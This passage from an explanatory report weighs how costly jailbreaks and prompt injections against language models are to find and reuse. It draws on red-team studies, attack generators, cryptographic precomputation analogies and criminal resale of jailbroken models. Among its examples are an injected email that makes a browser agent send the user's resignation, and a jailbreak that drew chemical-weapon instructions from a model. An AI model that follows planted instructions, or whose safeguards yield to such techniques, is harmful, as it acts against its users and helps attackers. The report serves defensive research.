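Even when nobody finds a working attack, the number of failed attempts can help estimate the minimum cost of finding one. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a podcast episode with FAR.AI's head Adam Gleave, the researchers tried about 1,500 combined attacks. If 1,500 attacks drawn at random from some source all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 500 attacks from that source would work. An attacker should then expect to pay for at least 500 tries. FAR.AI's own calculation may be more elaborate, but any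 estimate of this kind applies only to attacks from the same source.

FAR.AI acknowledges that its researchers held some attacks back and that its prices assume an attacker who makes little effort. According to The Cognitive Revolution's account, the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. An attacker who studied each refusal and adjusted the next attempt might well do better. FAR.AI also warns that its prices measure how hard an attack is to find, not what anyone would pay for it on a market.

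The large price differences on the leaderboard between models of the same period are still some of the best support for this view, because they suggest that developers have a good deal of control over the price of an attack. FAR.AI attributes the strongest results to more than a year of steady investment in layered defences, and reports that known defences exist for every weakness it found. It also describes an attacker's search as a race, in which the attacker may give up or attract enough attention to get caught before finding a way in. A higher price allows more time for either to happen.

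But a price of $14,000 may protect less than it appears to. It is under half of the $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues allow their richest novice, although the true price could be much higher and most novices would have less. The cost is also fixed, so over 100,000 requests it comes to only 14 cents each. Attackers can also choose their model, so someone who could do the same harm with any of the four would need to pay only the $58 for Grok.

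The computation study by Ehghaghi and colleagues suggests that a single figure for the computation an attack needs can mislead, even for one model. The study plotted "risk-compute curves", which show how the risk that an attack succeeds grows with the computation spent, for ten language models at four stages of training, using three attacks and two sets of harmful requests. Within one model, the computation needed for a successful attack differed by up to about five times between categories of harm. Safety training by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, raised the overall computation needed, but some categories still needed much less than others. Further alignment training did not always increase the computation needed. An attacker interested in one category needs only enough computation for that category, so the average over all categories may be a poor guide to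 the protection a model gives.

In their comparison of large and small models, the larger ones were harder to break with a search that uses the model's internals to guide each step, but size made little difference to low-effort attacks built from templates, ready-made wordings into which an attacker inserts each new request. Once someone has invented a template, anyone can reuse it, so in this respect it is closer to the output of an amortized attack's generator than to a search.

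All these prices are for models that newer ones have overtaken. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers more recent models but reports the chance that one attempt succeeds instead of a price. In its tests of safeguards against help with chemical weapons, the chance was 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, both from November 2026. These rates can't be converted into prices because an average for one attempt doesn't show how the successes are spread across requests.

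### "Very costly" and how to grade what gets through

In June 2026, Anthropic made the view's central claim about a commercial product. When it restored access to Claude Fable 5, which it had suspended because of US export controls, it wrote that its classifiers make successful jailbreaks "very costly and high-effort to produce". The post gives no figure for that cost. A month later, FAR.AI failed to find a universal jailbreak in the same model, which fits the claim within the limits of that test. Both the post and the test concern the cost of producing a jailbreak, and neither gives a figure for the cost of using one that somebody else has produced.

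The same post uses "safety margin" to mean a band of blocked requests rather than a gap in cost. Anthropic deliberately sets the line between blocked and allowed requests so that its classifier also blocks many that are probably harmless, and these make up the margin. A weak jailbreak may get a request from this band answered without reaching anything dangerous. The margin also means that ordinary users have reasonable requests refused.

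Anthropic expects people to find some jailbreaks anyway, and with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google it has drafted a scale for grading them. The scale, described in a follow-up post, has five levels of severity for cybersecurity jailbreaks, from 0 to 4, with each level meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The level depends on the sum of four scores. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, and breadth is how many different offensive tasks it works on. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack once they have it. Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

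The last two scores come close to the distinction between marginal and fixed cost. A generator that is hard to build but simple to run would score high on ease of weaponization. It would score zero on discoverability while its makers kept it confidential. If they posted it online, it would get the maximum discoverability score, and its total would rise even though the generator hadn't changed. Severity can also fall as circumstances change. In one of Anthropic's hypothetical examples, a jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell, a well-known software flaw. The jailbreak is serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but scores zero today because every scanner can find it.

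The draft's measure of discoverability has one weakness, which is that it combines two different obstacles. A technique scores zero if finding it takes months of specialist work, but it can also score zero if a trusted person has found it and is keeping it secret. The work is a lasting obstacle for anyone who has to repeat it, but the secret can get out in an afternoon, and then nobody has to. An assessor who gives a new generator a zero should therefore check which obstacle the score reflects.

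Outside researchers have reason to want a common scale. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, complains that developers dispute the severity of the jailbreaks people report to them, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act at all. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, proposed a rating system in the style of CVSS, the standard scale for flaws in ordinary software. According to Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026), it grades a jailbreak by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. A shared scale would help developers decide which reports to deal with first, but to judge whether attackers can afford an attack, they would also need to know what attackers are willing to pay.

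### Who pays the fixed cost

This view depends heavily on whether attackers can reuse their work. A burglar who spends an hour drilling through one safe door has to spend another hour on the next, but someone who finds a universal jailbreak for a language model, or trains a good attack generator, can give it to others, who then skip the search.

In the earlier invented example, a search costs $10 per request, and a generator costs $5,000 to build and 20 cents per request to use. An attacker with 100 requests and a budget of $500 can't afford to search, which would cost $1,000, or to build and use the generator, which would cost $5,020. If everyone has to build their own generator, the high fixed cost protects the system from this attacker at least as well as the cost of searching does. But if someone sells copies for $50, this attacker would pay only $70 in total. The seller would recover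 the $5,000 after 100 sales, and a hobbyist or researcher might give the generator away.

A high fixed cost therefore protects against small attackers only as long as nobody with a larger budget builds the tool and shares it. The safety case has to consider how much the novice would pay and also how much anyone who might build the tool for other reasons would pay. A survey of would-be attackers won't cover those other builders.

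A defender can also get real protection by making each use of an attack expensive. In the earlier example, the risk of losing accounts raised the generator's cost to $10.20 per request. The buyer still pays only $50 for the generator, but making 100 requests brings the total to $1,070, more than twice the budget. This works only if the defender notices a fair share of the failed attempts and the attacker can't easily replace a banned account. The separate ban test that Clymer and colleagues propose would measure how hard accounts are to replace. The institute's estimates in hours and FAR.AI's in dollars measure how hard it is to find a jailbreak, so they can't be used to tell whether a model has this second kind of protection.

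## The view that search cost is not protection

Other researchers accept that some attacks are expensive, but doubt that the cost is a property of the defended system. A measured cost may only reflect how well people have searched so far, and an attacker may be able to use the results of a search that somebody else has done. Cryptographers have known about both problems for decades, although people who use cryptography have sometimes forgotten the second.

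### Measured costs are upper bounds

The true cost of attacking a system is the cost of the cheapest attack that exists, whether or not anyone has found it. Testers can only compare the attacks they try, so

true cost = cheapest of all attacks ≤ cheapest of the attacks tried = measured cost.

If testers break a model for $300, an attacker need not pay more than about $300 and might pay much less. A defender wants to know the minimum an attacker must pay, but no experiment can establish that for attacks nobody has thought of. FAR.AI's estimate of more than $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 therefore doesn't rule out a cheaper attack.

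The gap between the two costs can be very large. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences. Most were meant to stop prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page or email so that an AI assistant reading it follows them instead of its user. The original evaluations had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, but they used fixed lists of known attacks or general-purpose searches with small budgets. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, used more computation, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

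Against two defences that change how the assistant's instructions are laid out, a fixed list of attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, while an adapted search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injections, the fixed list succeeded 2% of the time and the adapted search 96%. The best search by Beyer and colleagues got past circuit breakers on only 11% of requests, but Nasr and colleagues later got past them on every request, using an attacking model that learned from its failures. The two teams ran different tests, but the first result still made circuit breakers look much harder to break than they were.

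Several of the defences hardly slowed the search. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no added defence, the automated search needed a median of 13 queries for its first success, counting only successful cases. Adding one of seven defences raised the median to between 14 and 46. GPT-5 Mini was harder to break. Within 800 queries, the search succeeded in 75% of cases without an added defence and in 47% to 81% with one. Nasr and colleagues believe that more queries would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this.

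People did better than the automated search. More than 500 entered a contest with $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat all 40 challenges. The prize money came to $500 per challenge, but most contestants can't have won anything, so their labour was almost free. In the 29 cases that both attempted, the contestants as a group always succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69%.

These results are a good reason to distrust a low success rate from a weak test. They are less informative about the cost of attack, because Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and tested whether the defences could be broken, not how hard it was. Nasr and colleagues also grant that filters can stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, and the novices in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues may make attacks of that kind. That safety case also relies on people paid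 to beat the particular safeguards being tested, so its measured cost should be closer to the true cost than a figure from a fixed list of old attacks, though nobody knows how close.

Nasr and colleagues left out defences in which the assistant settles its plan before reading any untrusted text, because the team's attacks would have been bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Planted instructions can't change a plan that is already settled, so this protection doesn't depend on how much searching an attacker must do. But it suits only some tasks, because an assistant often has to read an email before deciding what to do about it.

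### Why the gap is hard to close for language models

A failed attack on an image classifier was informative because the rules for what an attacker could change were clear, a wrong label was easy to recognize, and automated attacks found damaging changes better than any person could. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, a 2025 position paper by Rando, Zhang and colleagues, argues that researchers lost all three advantages when they turned to language models. An attacker may write any text, and nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer. People still find worse inputs than automated methods do, so a defender can't trust a program to find the worst case. Rando and colleagues add that the image problem itself remains largely unsolved after a decade of work.

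Their account also shows how a measured cost can be too low. Some automatic judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless. If a $10 attack produces only harmless answers, a harmful one might cost far more. A measured cost is therefore an upper bound only if the answers counted as successes were actually harmful. Judges can also miss real successes, because an attack that works on the target may work on the judge too. Companies also update their models without saying so, so a cost measured in March may be for a model that has been replaced by April.

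Rando and colleagues acknowledge that others think layered defences may offer enough security even if they only make harm less likely. They object that nobody can yet analyse or quantify the security of existing defences in a well-defined way. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the cost of an attack as a safety margin, because they need to know how large the margin is.

### One search, many buyers

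Even if testers knew the true cost, a limit on what each attacker can spend would not limit the total spent on developing an attack. A seller can pay for the search and recover the money from many buyers, as with the $5,000 generator sold in $50 copies.

Criminals already buy AI in roughly this way. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that underground marketplaces sell jailbroken models, and that high cost is one of the barriers to criminal use that have started to fall. SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) describes one seller, Kriminal.ai, which the security company ThreatDown investigated in August 2026. Its operators advertise an AI without restrictions and deny that it is a jailbreak of someone else's model. According to ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, the site's code shows that it relies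 mainly on xAI's model Grok. The site adds the same block of instructions to every request to get around Grok's safeguards.

The cheapest subscription costs $12.99 a month for about 200 messages, or 6.5 cents each, and customers don't need to know how to write a jailbreak. One reusable block of text has the form of a universal jailbreak, but ThreatDown gives no success rate for it. The operators' claim that 99% of questions get an answer comes from their advertising.

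The operators' other figures suggest a small business. They claim more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, or about eight messages per user. At ten cents each, the price without a subscription, those messages would have brought in $1,840. Subscriptions may have brought in more, but the operators also have to pay for the models they rent. A business of this size could easily afford the $58 that FAR.AI estimated for a jailbreak of Grok 4.5, a newer version than those named in the site's code, but it would struggle to afford $14,000. The site also offers Claude for long documents, but its code doesn't show how the operators obtain it. The case shows that people resell jailbroken access, but not that they can do so when the jailbreak is expensive to find.

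Resale also shifts the risk of an account ban to the operators, who hold the account with the AI company. A customer can send a request that gets flagged without losing an account there, but if the company closes the operators' account, every customer loses access to that model at once. ThreatDown is pessimistic about shutting such services down because the AI company, the web host and the payment firm each see only part of the business, and someone would have to complain to each separately.

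In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. The agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The access these resellers sell to commercial models may or may not come with a jailbreak. The agency also said that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses and were easy to detect, and that ordinary security practice could have prevented nearly all of them. Its report is evidence that attackers use tools and access that others have prepared, but it provides little information about how much a good jailbreak costs.

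Criminals can also buy skill. The security company Sophos has seen more offers since January 2026 to hire or partner with specialists who can use AI for other criminals. But Rapid7, another security company, cautions that there is limited independent evidence of what GhostGPT, one AI product sold to criminals, can do. It treats WormGPT, which its creator shut down in 2023, as a case study in how persistent a criminal brand can be, so some buyers may be paying for little more than the name.

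### Precomputed keys and passwords

Cryptographers have long dealt with attackers who do most of their work in advance. A cipher scrambles a message using one of N possible secret keys. An attacker who knows the original message can try every key, but this takes up to N steps and must be repeated for each new target. Or the attacker can encrypt one common message under every key, store all N results, and find each later key with a single look-up. But the table may be too large to store. Hellman (1980) found a compromise between these two methods in *A Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off*.

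The attacker picks a message that many people are likely to send, such as a row of blank spaces, encrypts it under some key, and shortens the result to the length of a key. The attacker then encrypts the same message under this new key, and repeats the process for t steps to form a chain of keys. The attacker builds m such chains and stores only the first and last keys of each. To find a target's key, the attacker takes the target's encryption of the common message, shortens it, and continues the chain from there until it reaches one of the stored last keys. If the target's key lies on the chain that ends there, recomputing that chain from its first key reveals the target's key.

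One table of this kind covers nearly m × t keys while storing only m pairs. Chains merge when they reach the same key, so adding or lengthening chains helps little once m × t² exceeds N. Hellman therefore sets both m and t to N^(1/3) and builds N^(1/3) tables, each of which shortens the results differently. Storage and work per target are then both about N^(2/3). With a million possible keys, there are 100 tables, each with 100 chains of 100 steps. The attacker stores 10,000 pairs and needs about 10,000 steps per target instead of up to a million, although some keys will be missing from the tables. Building the tables takes about a million steps, as much as one complete search.

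Hellman estimated the cost of attacking the US Data Encryption Standard, which had 56-bit keys. A machine costing about $4 million would spend roughly a year preparing its tables and then recover 100 keys a day. Over five years at full capacity, each key would cost about $10, give or take a factor of ten, compared with about $5,000 by exhaustive search. An attacker who wanted only a few keys would spend less on exhaustive search, since $4 million would pay for 800 searches. In *Making a Faster Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off*, Oechslin later halved the calculations needed for each attack.

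Hellman also noted that the tables can fail when a cipher is used in a way that makes each block of the message affect how the next one is encrypted. The same words then no longer always produce the same result, so an attacker who merely knows what a message said cannot use the tables, though exhaustive search still works.

Salts protect stored passwords on the same principle. A careful website stores only a hash of each password, which is the output of a function that is hard to reverse. Without salts, an attacker can hash a billion likely passwords once and use the table against every stolen database. A salt is a random value, not necessarily secret, that the website creates for each account, stores beside the hash and mixes into the password before hashing. Two people with the same password then have different hashes, and a table made for one salt is useless for another. Guessing a single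 account's password takes no more work than before, but the attacker has to repeat the work for each account.

Language models have no obvious equivalent of a salt. Everyone who uses the same version of a model uses the same parameters, so a jailbreak that works from one account will often work from another.

### Logjam

In an attack called Logjam, much of the work of breaking one internet user's connection could be reused to break others. When a browser and a website set up a secure connection, they can agree on a secret key by the Diffie-Hellman method, which uses a large public prime number. An eavesdropper who can solve the discrete logarithm problem for that prime can work out the key. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) explains that most of the work in the best method for solving it depends only on the prime, so an attacker can do that part once and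 reuse it against every connection with the same prime.

In 2015, researchers carried out this attack on two 512-bit primes, a short length left over from US export rules of the 1990s. The preparation took seven days for each prime, and breaking a connection then took a median of 70 seconds. The preparation used about 89,000 core-hours (hours on one processor core), while each connection used about 0.7 core-hours on a 36-core server. The one-time preparation therefore took more than 100,000 times as much computing time as breaking each connection.

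This mattered mainly because websites shared primes. Of the popular sites that still accepted the short length, 92% used one of two primes, and a flaw in the protocol let an attacker force connections to use that length. About 8% of the million most popular sites were vulnerable. Adrian and colleagues estimated that a government could plausibly do the same computation for a 1,024-bit prime. Doing it for a single prime of that length would have allowed eavesdropping on 18% of popular secure sites.

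Mathematicians already knew that the work could be reused. Adrian and colleagues write that the people who deployed the systems seemed to have forgotten this, and that textbooks could mislead by describing the work needed for a single break. By 2017, better software and hardware had cut the preparation from a week to about two days. Browser makers responded to the attack by rejecting short primes.

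### What happens if preparation counts as free

Ignoring the fixed cost is also a mistake. Cryptographers commonly say that a system has b bits of security if no algorithm running in time 2^b or less can break it with high probability. Bernstein and Lange (2013) point out in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* that this definition counts the time to run an attack but not the time to find it, so an algorithm that contains the results of an enormous precomputation can still count as fast.

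Bernstein and Lange gave strong evidence that, by this definition, several standard systems fall well short of the 128 bits of security people had attributed to them. For elliptic-curve cryptography, the exponent drops by a factor of about 1.5, which would turn 2^128 steps into roughly 2^85. Yet they say that users have nothing to worry about, because anyone who tried to use these attacks would first have to construct them, which would take far more computation than an ordinary attack. They recommend changing the definition to count hardware as well as time, and to consider only attacks that somebody could actually construct.

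Studies that leave out the computation needed to train a generator can lead to the same error, but the published amounts are far below what it takes to break a cryptographic system. A single researcher could afford the 100 processor-hours reported in *TROJail*.

### Cryptography relies on cost too

Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it takes more computation than current technology can deliver. They object to giving the same status to a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours. Taken literally, the claim that search cost is not protection would mean that most of modern cryptography is insecure. For example, nobody has proved that breaking the AES-128 cipher takes 2^128 steps. That figure also comes from the best practical attack known, and an attacker with unlimited time could try every key.

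Much of the difference is in the size of the search. A machine that tested a billion billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try all 2^128. If a billion attackers each ran one, the search would still take almost 11,000 years. Pooling money makes no practical difference to a margin that large, but a few hundred customers could together pay for any jailbreak on FAR.AI's price list.

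The evidence behind the figures also differs. Cryptographers have attacked the same few mathematical problems for decades, and in 2013 Bernstein and Lange judged that progress against AES-128 and similar systems had slowed enough to support estimates of their strength, though new results can still overturn them. A defence for a language model may have been tested for only a few months by one team, on a model that its developer will soon replace.

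Cryptographers can also calculate what happens when an attacker prepares in advance or has many targets. An attacker who needs only one of a billion AES keys can expect to find one about a billion times sooner, which reduces 2^128 steps to about 2^98. A designer who finds that too low can use a longer key, since each extra bit doubles the work of an exhaustive search and adds almost none for the user. Developers of language models have no comparable way to widen the margin, since further alignment training does not reliably make attacks harder and stricter filters hinder ordinary users.

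## Two views on which cheap generators change little

The views described so far assume that attackers gain when attacks take less effort, but differ over how much the effort once required protected anyone. Some researchers doubt this assumption. One reason is that defenders can run the same generators and train their systems on the output. Another is that real attackers seldom ran laborious searches, so an easier search saves them nothing.

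### Attacks as training data

The usual way to harden a model is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model and then trains it to respond correctly to the inputs that fooled it. This takes a great many attacks, which is impractical if each one takes twenty minutes to find.

In *AdvPrompter*, Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write a short, readable addition to any harmful request. The trained generator took one or two seconds per prompt, while two established search methods took 21 and 23 minutes, so the generator was roughly 800 times as fast. Training it against the smaller target models took about 16 hours on two graphics processors, roughly as long as 45 searches if the hardware was comparable.

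The targets were open models from 2023. On requests outside its training set, the generator succeeded within ten attempts 96% of the time against Mistral-7b and 88% against Vicuna-7b, but only 8% against Llama 2, whose makers had put much more work into safety training. Starting the generator's training with attacks prepared against another model raised the Llama 2 figure to 46%. On the requests used for training, a single attempt succeeded 57% of the time against Vicuna-7b, while a separate search for each request succeeded 99% of the time. These rates were measured by checking responses for refusal phrases. A stricter judge lowered the ten-attempt figure for Vicuna-7b from 88% to 73%.

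The attacks also transferred to other models. Paulus and colleagues trained a generator against Vicuna-13b and tried its output on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which they could reach only by sending prompts. Even with one attempt, the generator did better than the two rival methods, which had to reuse one fixed string for every request.

Paulus and colleagues then used the generator for defence, having it write 2,000 attacks and training the target to refuse them. The attack success rate within six attempts fell from 93% to 2% for Mistral-7b and from 82% to 4% for Vicuna-7b. Scores on a test of general knowledge dropped by 0.3 points or less. Writing 2,000 prompts at two seconds each takes a little over an hour, while finding them at 21 minutes each would take about a month.

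Dong and colleagues had done something similar with image classifiers in 2020. They compared training on attacks from a step-by-step search, the standard method, with training on attacks from a generator that learned alongside the classifier. They counted a picture as safe only if the classifier got it right under every attack in a varied set. With the standard method, 48.3% of pictures were safe. A more thorough method, which worked out a range of attacks for each picture, raised this to 50.6% but took nearly five times as long to train. When a generator supplied the range of attacks instead, 50.0% were safe, and training was nearly twice as fast as with the standard method. The generator provided most of the thorough method's benefit in about a tenth of its training time.

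### Learning from a handful of attacks

A developer can also wait for attackers to reveal a jailbreak and then respond quickly. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested this with six known jailbreak strategies and three language models. The defender received a few successful examples of each strategy, had another language model write up to 1,000 variants per strategy, and used the variants to retrain a classifier that reads requests before the main model does.

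One example per strategy was enough for the defender to cut the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by a factor of more than 240. For attacks using altered versions of the strategies, which the defender had not seen, the success rate fell by a factor of more than 15. Most of this reduction depended on training the classifier on the variants. Across both kinds of attack, the success rate was about 12% when the classifier trained only on the observed examples and 1.3% when it trained on the full set of variants. The classifier blocked only slightly more harmless requests than before.

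The safety case by Clymer and colleagues relied on daily retraining, which shortens a generator's useful life only if training on a few of its outputs is enough to catch the rest. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that it might be, although none of their six strategies was a trained generator. Their altered attacks also came from prepared test sets, not from people responding to the new classifier. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows how the defender responds may find ways around that response.

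A fifteenfold cut may also be too small against someone who can easily retry. If an attack's success rate falls from 60% to 4%, there is still an 87% chance that at least one of fifty independent attempts will succeed, provided all requests are equally vulnerable. But the attacker would fail about 24 times for every success, and a defender who notices those failures can train on them.

According to Peng and colleagues, rapid response can prevent misuse only if the developer notices a new jailbreak early, the system is updated quickly, and the harm builds up over many exchanges. Rapid response comes too late if a single answer can do great damage.

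### OpenAI's trained attacker

A developer can attack its own product without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that the company trained by reinforcement learning to attack the agent in its Atlas browser. The agent reads web pages and email and acts on the user's behalf. Before settling on an attack, the attacker can try a draft in a simulator, see how the agent would reason and act, and revise the draft several times. It therefore still does some searching for each attack, though it starts with what it learned in training.

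OpenAI reports that this attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies that appeared in neither the company's human testing nor outside reports. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on such attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

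OpenAI has two advantages over outsiders. It can spend more on computation than most of them, and its attacker can read the agent's private reasoning, which users can't see. But the post gives no attack success rate before or after the update, so it is stronger evidence that a generator can find new attacks than that training on them made the agent safer. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved, and says it aims to make attacks more difficult and costly.

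### Whether hardening carries over to other attacks

All of this helps a defender only if training on one set of attacks also protects against the attacks other people will use. That protection can fail completely. One classifier that Dong and colleagues tested had been trained on Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack, the available attack that takes the least computation. It classified 79.9% of pictures correctly under that attack and 0.01% under the full set of attacks. A developer who tested it only with the attack used in training would have thought it the most robust model in the comparison.

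After hardening the two language models, Paulus and colleagues retrained the generator against the hardened versions, and it was about a third as effective as before. The defender still gained, but much less than against the old generator, whose success rate fell from 93% to 2%. Paulus and colleagues leave open whether many rounds of retraining on both sides would keep favouring the defender. Their hardening experiment covers only their own kind of generator, so it provides no evidence on whether hardening protects against other search methods.

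In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested carry-over more directly by comparing fast attacks that ignore real-world constraints with slower ones that obey them. For text, the fast attack misspelled words, while the realistic one swapped in synonyms. For botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, the fast attack altered numbers describing the traffic without keeping them consistent. For malware, the fast attack altered numbers describing a file, while the realistic one changed the file itself and checked that it still ran. The realistic attacks took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long per example.

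The table shows the share of realistic attacks that each system classified correctly, depending on what it was trained on. The text row is for a classifier of offensive tweets, and the botnet row is for one of three sets of traffic.

| System | No hardening | Cheap examples | Realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Botnet traffic | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

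Easily generated examples worked as well as realistic ones for botnets, helped somewhat with text, and were close to useless for malware. Generating four times as many barely changed the text and malware results. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that easily generated examples that fail at a small scale will fail at any scale, which is a strong conclusion to draw from three applications.

Their explanation is that training on cheap attacks helps when those attacks push inputs in the same direction as the realistic ones. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity was between 0.88 and 0.97 for botnets, where both kinds of attack relied mainly on the same feature of the traffic, but only 0.39 for malware. Another malware attack kept its numbers consistent with every rule the team had written down, but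 those were only some of the rules, and training on its output slightly lowered the detector's score.

Training text classifiers on one synonym-swapping attack also made them more resistant to a second, which chose its words differently. On the offensive tweets, the share classified correctly under the second attack rose from 18% to 45%. Training against one attack can therefore help against another if both make similar changes.

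So a fast generator helps a defender only if its attacks resemble what attackers will send. The most useful generator would imitate the realistic attacks that are slow to compute, but a defender may not need one, because the 1,500 realistic malware examples, at 45 seconds each, took about 19 hours of computing, which a security company can easily spare.

In one unusual case, generated attack data helped the defender but was of little use to an attacker. *EVAX* (Mirbagher Ajorpaz, Moghimi and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector for programs that steal data by exploiting the design of a computer's processor. Its generator produced only lists of readings that the processor's internal counters might show during an attack. Training on these lists improved detection of attacks from automated tools by 23.5%. The paper argues that nobody can reconstruct a working program from the readings. Text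 jailbreaks are different because the example that a defender trains on is also the finished attack.

### Attacks that defenders never see

Rapid response needs at least one example of an attack, and the most capable attackers may not provide one. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay from July 2026, argues that using a jailbreak reduces its value by making it easier to discover and fix, while the models it could unlock keep improving. Someone with a strong jailbreak may therefore do better to wait before using it.

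The essay puts this into a simple formula. Suppose the chance that an unused jailbreak still works halves every h months, and each doubling of the models' capabilities, which takes τ months, adds as much value as the jailbreak has today. The expected value of waiting Δ months, relative to using it now, is

2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ),

and this is greatest at

Δ = h / ln 2 − τ,

or at zero if that number is negative. The essay takes τ to be about 4.3 months, from a measure of the length of tasks that AI models can complete. A jailbreak with a half-life of three months is then best used at once, while one with a half-life of a year is best kept for 13 months.

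The formula gives no weight to getting paid sooner, which matters for long-lasting jailbreaks. The essay cites an estimate that undisclosed flaws in ordinary software survive for a median of about five years. With a half-life that long, the best wait under the formula is nearly seven years, which would suit a government better than a criminal who needs money soon. The essay offers no direct evidence that anyone is hoarding jailbreaks, though its author thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are.

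If they are, the attacks that companies observe are a poor sample of those that exist, and a classifier trained on them will look better than it is. Training an attacker inside the company partly helps, because it may independently find a jailbreak that someone is hoarding. If hoarders expect that to happen, h is shorter and they have less reason to wait.

Defenders also miss attacks that people are willing to report. In August 2026, Gleave and co-author Rich Barton-Cooper wrote that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. To report one involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, a researcher first had to be accepted into a programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. It was then unclear whether the researcher could warn another company whose model had the same weakness. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from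 their programmes for reporting security flaws.

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to the address that xAI gave for such reports, with evidence that the model had provided instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply. Peng and colleagues needed just one example of each strategy, so a developer that ignores a single report could miss the chance to block a whole class of attacks. Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work and that reporting programmes are the wrong tool. Gleave and Barton-Cooper disagree because some methods can block a class of jailbreaks after a few examples.

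They report one better arrangement, Anthropic's newer programme for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It accepts reports from anyone, requires no confidentiality agreement and lets people inform other companies. They want an independent body to handle reports this way for the whole industry, as the CERT Coordination Center has done for ordinary software since 1988.

### Attackers who never needed a search

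The other reason to expect little change is how criminals behave. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) contrasts the elaborate attacks in research papers with the simple tactics of actual attackers. A gradient shows how each small change to an input would affect a model's output, and it guides many of the searches described so far. The cropped and blurred phishing pages mentioned earlier, which anyone could make in an image editor, come from this paper.

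The same seems to hold for network intrusion detection systems. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats a point from Apruzzese and colleagues, that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to evade such systems. Outsiders can't see the detector's parameters and usually can't send it test queries. The most practical attacks are changes made blindly, which require neither kind of access. However, a successful evasion may leave no trace of how the attacker designed it, so the lack of evidence is weaker support than it seems.

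In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley offered an economic explanation for why most internet users come to no harm in a given year, despite making countless mistakes that somebody could exploit. They argued that anyone who attacks a whole population has to profit on average. A few people use their dog's name as a bank password, but finding out the names of a million dogs would cost far more than those few accounts are worth. An attack can therefore be possible, and even profitable against certain people, without being worth attempting on a large scale.

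In symbols, if an attack costs c per target, succeeds on a fraction q of targets and yields an average of G per success, it pays only if

q × G > c.

A cheap generator makes a difference only where the search was the attacker's main expense. Suppose one target in 400 yields $200, so the average target is worth 50 cents. A search at $10 per target would lose $9.50 each time. The generator in the earlier invented example costs about 21 cents per target over a million uses, which leaves a profit of 29 cents. But c also includes the attacker's other expenses. If contacting each target and collecting the money costs another dollar per target, the attack loses money even with a free generator.

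Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, take the defender's side of the same calculation. A hardened model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs, so a company should accept one only if it prevents enough successful attacks. Let A be the accuracy of the normal model, z the accuracy lost by hardening, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the normal model, that the hardened model is as accurate on attacks as on anything else, and that all errors cost the same. Hardening then breaks even when

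z = p × A.

If the normal model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the hardened model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using.

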